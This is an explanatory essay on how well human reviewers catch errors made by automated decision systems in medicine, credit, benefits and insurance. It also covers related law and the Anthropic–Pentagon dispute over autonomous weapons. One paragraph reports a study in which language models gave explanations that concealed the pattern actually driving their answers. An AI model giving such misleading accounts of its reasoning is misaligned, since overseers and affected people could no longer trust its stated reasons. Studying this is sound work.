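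In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of them. Radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant, so the gap overstates the difference in skill. ChestLink would have reported about 130 images without a radiologist, fewer than one in ten. Ten of those were abnormal, including one of the 617 images with critical findings.

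A second Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), gives a real example of how error changes with coverage. It tested another program on 1,961 X-rays at three cut-offs. The coverage and the number of missed images below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Abnormal images recognised | Images reported without a radiologist | Coverage | Abnormal images among them |
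|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 180 | 9% | about 1 |
| 99.0% | about 356 | 18% | about 12 |
| 98.0% | about 410 | 21% | about 25 |

Moving from the second cut-off to the third adds about 54 images to those the software reports alone, and about 13 of them are abnormal. The software is wrong on nearly one in four of the added images, although its average error rate over all the images it reports alone is only 6%. Chow's rule depends on the chance of error in each added case, so a hospital should consider the error rate among the added images when it chooses a cut-off.

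The study also compared how serious the missed findings were. When the researchers set the software to miss as many abnormal images as the radiologists' reports had, it missed twice as many critical cases (2.2% of all abnormal images, compared with 1.1% for the reports). A hospital can avoid this by choosing a stricter cut-off, but the software then handles fewer images, and those are probably the ones a radiologist reads fastest.

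## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors in insurance, credit and benefits

Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person gets it right. Many insurers, lenders and benefit offices also have people check the system's decisions, but few publish how many errors those people catch. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about a seventh to nine tenths of the errors they saw, and some also overturned many correct decisions. Review can therefore lower or raise the error rate, and an organisation has to test its own reviewers to find out which.

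### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system errs at rate p. Reviewers correct a share d of its errors and wrongly overturn a share f of its right decisions. If each case has only two possible answers, such as lend or refuse, the final error rate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The bank's loan system has a p of 10%. Suppose d is 60% and f is 2%. In 1,000 applications, the system makes 100 errors, and the loan officers correct 60 of them. They also turn 18 of the 900 right decisions into wrong ones. That leaves 58 errors, or 5.8%. If the officers caught all the system's errors, they would still add those 18, so with this f the rate can't fall below 1.8%.

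Review lowers the error rate only when the system's own error rate, p, is above f/(d + f), where d is the share of the system's errors that officers correct and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. Here that threshold is 3.2%. If the same officers checked a system that was wrong on 1% of applications, they would raise the error rate to about 2.4%.

It therefore matters which decisions people review. In the first loan example, the system refused 140 of 1,000 applicants, 95 of them wrongly, while only five of the 860 loans it approved went bad.

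| What the officers review | Files reviewed | Customers wrongly refused | Bad loans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Refusals only | 140 | 38 | 6 | 44 |

Reviewing only the refusals takes about a seventh of the work of reviewing every decision and leaves fewer errors, because the officers cannot wrongly refuse any of the 855 good loans already approved. Reviewing everything prevents about three more bad loans but causes 17 more wrong refusals. Even before counting the officers' time, that is worthwhile only if a bad loan does about six times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

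### What experiments have found

The best earlier benchmark is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the system was better. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and many tested people taking a system's advice rather than approving its decisions. Still, the pattern fits the formula, since a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

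Few experiments report both d and f, but *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) does. In this study, 801 untrained volunteers looked at pairs of faces. Most of the pairs were different people whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers recognised about 91% of the easier false matches and 79% of the harder ones, but did not accept 33% of the true matches.

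In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They knew that the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct, the figures were 79.7% and 82.3%.

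The last column applies the formula to a system that is wrong one time in ten.

| Reviewers | Errors caught (d) | Right answers rejected (f) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, easier false matches (Edakoth and colleagues) | 91% | 33% | 31% |
| Volunteers, harder false matches (Edakoth and colleagues) | 79% | 33% | 32% |
| Experts on teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | 44% | 10% | 15% |
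| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 46% | 18% | 21% |

All five groups would have made the system worse. A real office should do better than this, mainly because f is probably too high. Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest true matches, counted "not sure" as a rejection, and showed three false matches for every true one, which may have made people suspicious. They also hid the software's decisions. A mammogram has several possible ratings, so a reader can miss the right one in more ways than a loan officer can. An officer who has to write a reason before overturning a draft decision will also overturn fewer correct ones.

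The same obstacle also lowers d. In the teaching experiment, the experts changed their score in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of those where the AI was right. They often noticed that something was wrong but didn't change their score. An office that counts doubts instead of changed decisions would overestimate how often its reviewers correct errors.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found strong automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, also had little at stake. Loan officers may therefore do better than volunteers, but the radiologists' results show that experience alone doesn't guarantee this.

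Reviewers also do better when they are well equipped. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on debt cases in which the debtor never answered the lawsuit, so someone has to check the creditor's papers. The assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and they needed over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. These reviewers were checking documents rather than an AI's decisions, but the same design suits both tasks, because reviewers can check a figure in an AI's decision if they can see the payslip it came from.

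### Why reviewers miss errors

People are more likely to overlook things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors in a good AI system's output are rare targets of this kind.

The effect can already be severe when one case in ten is the kind reviewers are looking for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because a vote amplifies a mistake that most people make. For the same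 reason, a second and third loan officer may catch few additional errors.

The errors that remain in a more accurate system can also be harder for reviewers to catch. Edakoth and colleagues found that stricter settings made the software produce fewer false matches, but people accepted more than twice as large a share of those that remained. Even among four programs of similar accuracy, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many hard false matches from the worst as from the best. A company that changes its supplier therefore has to measure d again, even if p stays the same.

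Time pressure lowers detection by reducing the effort reviewers put into checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how detection falls with less checking, though its reviewer was an AI model. The model caught every planted error in a set of accounts when it could look up nine lines, 48% with three lookups, 32% with one and none without any. The study counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

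A reviewer who sees only a shortlist can't catch the system's omissions. The World Economic Forum article on the autonomy paradox gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI system's list of candidates. The recruiter can reject a poor candidate on the list but can't notice a good one the system left out. If half of the system's errors are omissions, a recruiter who catches 60% of the errors on the list catches only 30% of all errors.

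### Designs that raise the catch rate

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images and telling the screener immediately afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials, with hardly any extra false alarms. Later experiments showed that the benefit was largely confined to targets like the planted ones, so a bank that plants only arithmetic mistakes shouldn't expect its officers to get better at spotting forged payslips.

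Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a platform where people label medical images. They left the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback. The workers then missed fewer of the cancerous cells.

Reviewers can also decide before they see the machine's answer. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, people rely too much on a computer's marks on a medical image mainly when the marks are there from the start, and less when they appear after a first human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order with West Point cadets and members of the public, who identified an object before seeing advice. They rarely switched to wrong advice, at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Because the reviewer must do the whole job each time, this approach suits a small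 number of serious cases.

That and the 3.2% threshold are reasons to send reviewers fewer cases. But choosing which cases they see changes how people treat the rest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI system's predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives.

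Reviewers who see only the cases an AI flags also can't correct the errors it overlooks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of review for American food benefits. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those flagged, so only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. When staff corrected 60% of flagged errors in the simulation, reviewing flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary checks of unflagged cases raised that number to 24. The flagging and correction rates are assumptions, so a benefit office would have to measure its own.

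### Michigan and Robodebt

Two of the worst failures of automated decisions involved fixed rules and no machine learning. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, sent a questionnaire if they didn't match, and could find a person guilty of fraud if no answer came in time. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

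The state later reviewed its fraud findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings that the system made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some part, 44% were wrong. Like the bank's figure for wrong refusals, these percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all claims. They are rare evidence from real decisions that human involvement is associated with fewer errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, the process wrongly accused nearly 10,000 claimants. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

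Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used an even simpler rule. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The rule assigned her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government billed her unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

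The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a government lawyer could see the problem with averaging income without knowing the error rate. In 2019, the government accepted in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". The government settled a class action for about A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

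Adding reviewers to Australia's Robodebt scheme would not have fixed it if they had checked only the calculation, which was usually correct. To find the errors, they would have needed people's payslips, but the scheme saved money by no longer having staff collect them.

### Automated denials and what appeals show

In the United States, patients have sued several health insurers over automated denials. Most of what the public has heard about these systems comes from the patients' side and remains an allegation.

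The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a statistical model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It was trained on earlier patients' records, so it is closer to AI than MiDAS was. In a 2023 complaint, families of patients allege that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors and that it has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. Part of a similar suit against Humana also went forward that year.

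Cigna's PxDx system uses a fixed rule to check whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify a test or treatment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the account and says the process speeds up payment. In March 2025, a California judge let part of a lawsuit over the system go ahead, but made no finding about how many denials were wrong. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors must have caught almost none of the system's errors, since nobody can read a patient's file in that time.

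The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Lawmakers use similar reasoning in a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). They cite government reports that private Medicare plans reversed 75% of appealed denials in 2018 and 95% in 2026, and take the 2018 figure to suggest that the original denials were often unfounded.

But in the 2018 report, people appealed only about 1% of denials. Out of 10,000 denials, that makes 100 appeals and 75 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake and the other 25 denials appealed were right, between 75 and 9,975 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which raises the share of reversals. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been right on the evidence available.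 Ill patients with good cases may give up, and nobody appeals a wrong approval.

A random sample avoids these problems. In 2022, the same government inspectors had experts examine a sample of denied requests at private Medicare plans and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 75%, but it would still mean 1,300 wrong denials in 10,000, and appeals would have corrected fewer than one in ten of them. Appeals are good evidence of what kinds of wrong denials occur, but not of how many there are.

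### Medicare's WISeR trial

Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing AI in prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get approval before giving a treatment. The trial, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers certain services that the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests and may use AI. A clinician must review every denial, but approvals can go through without a clinician's review. This "refusals only" design makes sense if wrong denials do the most harm.

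In Texas, the system initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after the contractor's doctors reviewed the rest, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which relies on reporting by Washington Post Intelligence. Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the doctors approved about 220 of the 380 that the system hadn't, or 58%, so they clearly weren't signing whatever the software proposed. But these figures aren't enough to calculate d, because nobody has published how many of the 380 deserved approval, or how many of the final 160 denials were wrong.

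Other contractors seem to have done worse. The digital-rights group EFF sued for the trial's records and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the target was 72 hours. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's administrators mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" in a letter to Virtix.

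Many of the failures had little to do with AI. Ohio's contractor missed two deadlines for opening its online portal, and New Jersey's had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. The delays still hurt people. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only at the clinic that he needed approval. An evaluation that counts only wrong decisions would miss his case, since he eventually got the injection.

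The way Medicare pays the companies may also weaken the review. They receive a share of the spending they prevent, but lose their share for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce their rates by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. If patients appeal as rarely as they did in private Medicare plans, the companies will usually earn as much from a wrong denial as from a right one. This is a reason not to let the companies measure their own d and f, though it doesn't show that any clinician denied care for money.

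The first independent results compare the six states with the rest of the country over six months. Patients in the six states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The trial probably caused the drop, because use barely changed for services that Medicare had planned to include but then left out, as Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The effect shrank in the second quarter.

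Medicare would see a drop in treatment whether the reviewers were stopping useless injections, the reviewers were stopping necessary ones, or doctors had given up on the paperwork. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful. A blind outside review of random cases, as suggested for Utah's pilot, could settle this if it covered both approvals and denials. WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, though some in Congress want to stop it sooner.

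### Why credit could go further

Lenders have for decades used scores to approve loans, and many loans now involve no loan officer. Upstart, an American lending platform, said in 2025 that it had fully automated more than 90% of its loans. Its systems are surely wrong about some borrowers, but wrong approvals are easier to tolerate in lending than wrong denials are in medicine.

One reason is that a lender can recover the cost of its errors by charging all borrowers slightly more, but an insurer can't make up for a patient's months of pain by raising everyone's premiums. Suppose a bank lends €8,000 each to 1,000 customers, 3% of them default, and the bank loses 60% of what each defaulter borrowed. It loses €144,000 on €8 million, or 1.8%, and can add that to the interest rate.

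The bank also finds out when it was wrong, because borrowers start missing payments within months and it can compare the defaults with the system's predictions. The bank's loan limits cap the harm from each mistake, since a loan of €8,000 can't lose much more than €8,000. They don't cap the total if many loans fail together, as in a recession, so the bank also needs to limit how much it lends through the system before it sees results.

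All of this concerns approvals. The bank still can't see which of its refusals were wrong, and it doesn't bear most of the harm when a good customer goes without a loan. Some lenders check how refused applicants later repaid other lenders. This helps a little, but the applicants who found another lender may have been more likely to repay than the rest. The evidence for automated approval is therefore much stronger than the evidence for automated refusal, and a bank with few loan officers should have them review refusals.

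Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while when managers watch the wrong number. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs a company that sells decision software to banks and insurers, told Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, that a firm can automate a larger share of its decisions while approving more bad loans. He recommends tracking how often people override the system. The override rate helps to find types of case that go wrong repeatedly, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 10% of the system's decisions are wrong (p), and officers override 60% of the wrong decisions (d) and 2% of the correct ones (f). They then override 7.8% of all decisions and cut the error rate to 5.8%. Overriding the same share at random would raise the error rate to 16.2%.

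### A test for a review desk

A manager can measure d and f directly, and should do so even where the law requires a human reviewer. She collects 1,000 past cases for which two experienced employees, working separately, have agreed on the right answer. She attaches a wrong draft decision to 100 of them, copying the kinds of mistakes the system makes, including omissions, and attaches the right decision to the other 900. She mixes these cases into the reviewers' normal work over several weeks. The reviewers know that test cases exist but can't tell which ones they are, and no test decision reaches a customer.

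The share of wrong drafts should match the system's real error rate. If the system is wrong on 1% of cases and the manager plants errors in 10%, the reviewers will be more alert than usual and the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch. To match the 1% rate, she needs to spread the 100 errors over about 10,000 cases, or use fewer errors and accept a less precise result.

Suppose the reviewers correct 60 of the 100 errors and overturn 18 of the 900 right decisions. The true share of errors they correct (d) is then probably between 50% and 69%, and the true share of right decisions they overturn (f) is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. The error rate after review is therefore between about 4% and 8%, which is low enough if the desk has to get below 10% but too high if it has to get below 3%.

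The manager should count only changed decisions, not comments or doubts. She should calculate d separately for the most harmful errors, because reviewers who catch 90% of misspelt names but only 10% of forged payslips may still have a respectable average. She should also compare d between mornings and late afternoons, and between quiet and busy days.

These reviewers remove 42 errors per 1,000 cases. If each review costs €5, the bank pays €5,000, or about €119 per error removed. That is worth paying to correct a wrongly refused mortgage, but not a mistake over a €40 refund. If the desk fails on accuracy or cost, she can change one thing and run the test again with new cases. For example, she could hide the system's draft until the reviewer has answered.

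## When a low error rate is not enough in law and war

Some limits on autonomous decisions would remain even if AI systems hardly ever made mistakes. European law restricts automated loan refusals whatever the system's error rate. The main reasons are that someone should be answerable for a serious decision, and that the person it affects should be able to learn why it was made and object. A bank can meet both demands without having an officer approve every loan decision. Autonomous killing in war is harder to justify in this way, and its error rate is largely unknown.

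### Who answers for a decision

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the accountability argument in 2007, about weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that someone must be answerable for a grave decision and that a machine can't be. He added that the people behind the machine may have had no control over the particular decision, so blaming them would be unfair. If all of this is true, nobody is answerable, and the machine shouldn't make the decision however accurate it is.

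The premise that grave decisions always need someone answerable can mean that someone must explain the decision, pay for the harm or accept punishment. When a sound bridge collapses in a flood that no engineer could have foreseen, people expect an investigation and perhaps compensation, but don't insist that anyone go to prison. The premise is therefore strong for explanation and compensation but weaker for punishment, except where someone has deliberately used force.

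Few people think today's machines can be held accountable for their decisions. If a court fined an AI system, its owner would pay. If the owner deleted the system, that would fix a problem rather than punish the system.

The claim about control is the weakest part of the argument, because the law often makes people pay for harm they didn't control. A bank has to compensate a customer for a clerk's mistake even if no manager saw the file. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also treat software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation when a defect causes injury, property damage or lost data, even if nobody was careless. Those rules don't cover the money a customer loses when a bank wrongly refuses her a loan, so she would need another legal claim.

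Liability also fails if each party can blame another. In the SCHUFA case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the scoring company, how it had calculated her score. As the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) recounts, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the details secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. But a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so it couldn't have explained the refusal either. The court treated the score as a decision partly to close this gap.

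Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee that the right person answers for a mistake. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She hadn't been watching the road, but the software, which she had no part in designing, had also failed to recognise the pedestrian.

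Sparrow's argument is strongest when applied to criminal punishment. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who sends out a weapon in good faith may have neither when it kills a family. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that societies already set a tolerable level of failure for engineered products, and blame those who build or use something that doesn't meet it. On this view, an officer who knowingly uses a weapon with too high an error rate is responsible for the deaths that follow, even though he chose none of the victims.

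This reply is convincing when someone has measured the error rate and a named person has accepted it. A bank can do both. It can make one manager responsible for the loan system, give her the power to switch it off, and keep records of why the system refused each customer. The accountability argument then gives the bank no further reason to have an officer approve every refusal. An army that doesn't know its weapon's error rate can't give the same reply.

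### Reasons and a chance to object

A similar argument is that people are entitled to know why an organisation has made a serious decision against them, and to contest it. An AI system that can't give reasons for such a decision therefore shouldn't make it alone.

Accuracy doesn't remove this entitlement to reasons, because a customer whom the bank was right to refuse may still want to know what she could change. Reasons also help people find individual errors that an average error rate doesn't show. If the system refused a customer because an old database lists a debt she has repaid, she may be the only person who can spot the mistake.

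AI systems can sometimes give reasons for their decisions. When a system applies a fixed rule, the rule explains the decision. A trained classifier has no reasons in the ordinary sense, but a bank that uses one to decide on loans can change one fact in an application at a time and see when the decision changes. It could then tell a customer that she would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income. Language models readily write explanations, but these can be misleading. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Loan officers can also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but a manager can question them.

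An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer must be able to understand which of his data Dun & Bradstreet used and how. An explanation of the "€300 more" kind, which tells him how different data would have changed the result, may be suitable, but just handing over the algorithm isn't. If Dun & Bradstreet says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much he may see.

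The argument therefore supports a duty to explain and a right of appeal more than it supports human approval. An appeal can come after the decision if the harm is reversible, as with the loan. A right of appeal also works only if people use it, and patients appealed only about 1% of the private Medicare denials described earlier.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the four main sets of rules on automated decisions in Europe and California sets a maximum error rate.

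| Rules | Whom or what they cover | What the organisation must offer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | People facing a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A permitted legal ground, plus human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | None |
| UK data protection law since February 2026 | People facing a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Information, human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | None |
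| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 at the earliest | High-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | None, though suppliers must state the system's accuracy |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Larger businesses that automate major decisions about consumers, workers and applicants | Notice, an explanation on request and usually a way to opt out or appeal to a person | None |

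Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits these decisions in principle, even if the customer doesn't object. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The bank could rely on the contract or on consent, but it would then have to let a refused customer bring her case to a person. According to PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide to European data protection, that person needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should look at all the relevant data.

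The SCHUFA judgment extends the article to a company that only supplies a score, provided that its client "draws strongly" on it. The court didn't say how strongly. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but one that overrides a fifth of the scores might not. The court also said that national laws authorising such decisions must require measures to minimise the risk of errors, but it gave no figure for an acceptable error rate.

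The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft by the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament come next. The original Article 22 applies until those talks produce a new law.

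Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. A British bank no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law to automate a loan refusal, as long as it provides the safeguards in the table. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards apply only if a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a bank might avoid them by having an officer click "accept". If a review desk catches hardly any planted errors, that would be good evidence that its involvement isn't meaningful. The UK regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

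The EU AI Act's human oversight duty is not yet in force for most of the systems it will cover. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias (relying too much on the output), ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

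The delay matters because systems already in use when the duty starts are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces its loan system in November 2027 could run it for years without complying. Public authorities get no permanent exemption and have until August 2030 to comply. Driverless cars are largely outside the Act because EU vehicle law covers them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to such products.

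In 2025, California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already automate such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Much of the data that banks collect for consumer loans is also exempt because a federal privacy law covers it. Under a separate California law, in force since 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional, not an algorithm, can decide for a health insurer that care isn't medically necessary. That law is closer to a ban on autonomous decisions, because even a more accurate algorithm wouldn't satisfy it.

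A bank could therefore comply with most of these rules while using a system that is wrong one time in ten, or break them with one that is never wrong. Legislators have some reason to regulate the process instead of the error rate, because a rate that is tolerable for refunds would be disastrous for drugs. But a manager can then learn very little from compliance about whether a system is accurate enough.

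### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The EU AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, a dispute in early 2026 raised the question of who decides whether AI is reliable enough to kill without human approval.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

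He objected to surveillance because of democratic values, but to the weapons mainly because of errors. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but called current frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He also argued that, without proper oversight, the weapons couldn't match the judgement of trained soldiers. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon hadn't accepted. He didn't say what error rate current models have or what rate would be low enough.

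The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on its use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company would dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said officials threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply chain risk. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential and the other treated it as dangerous. The label would forbid Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's software, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The Pentagon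 applied the label in March, and Anthropic sued.

Both sides could appeal to accountability. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, which favours the Pentagon, and Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable has a duty not to sell it for a use in which it may kill the wrong people, as a brake maker would. The Pentagon's assurance about its intentions doesn't settle the matter, because "any lawful use" would have left it free to change them.

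### Rules for autonomous weapons

US policy doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without approving each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

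On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That wasn't enough because the conference works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

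In 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed more broadly that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

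These phrases could describe very different arrangements. An officer who approves each target is in control, but an officer who sends a drone to search an area for an hour and can call it back is arguably in control too. Only the first arrangement rules out autonomous decisions. The nuclear agreement is clearer because it names a single decision.

### Why the error rate in war is hard to know

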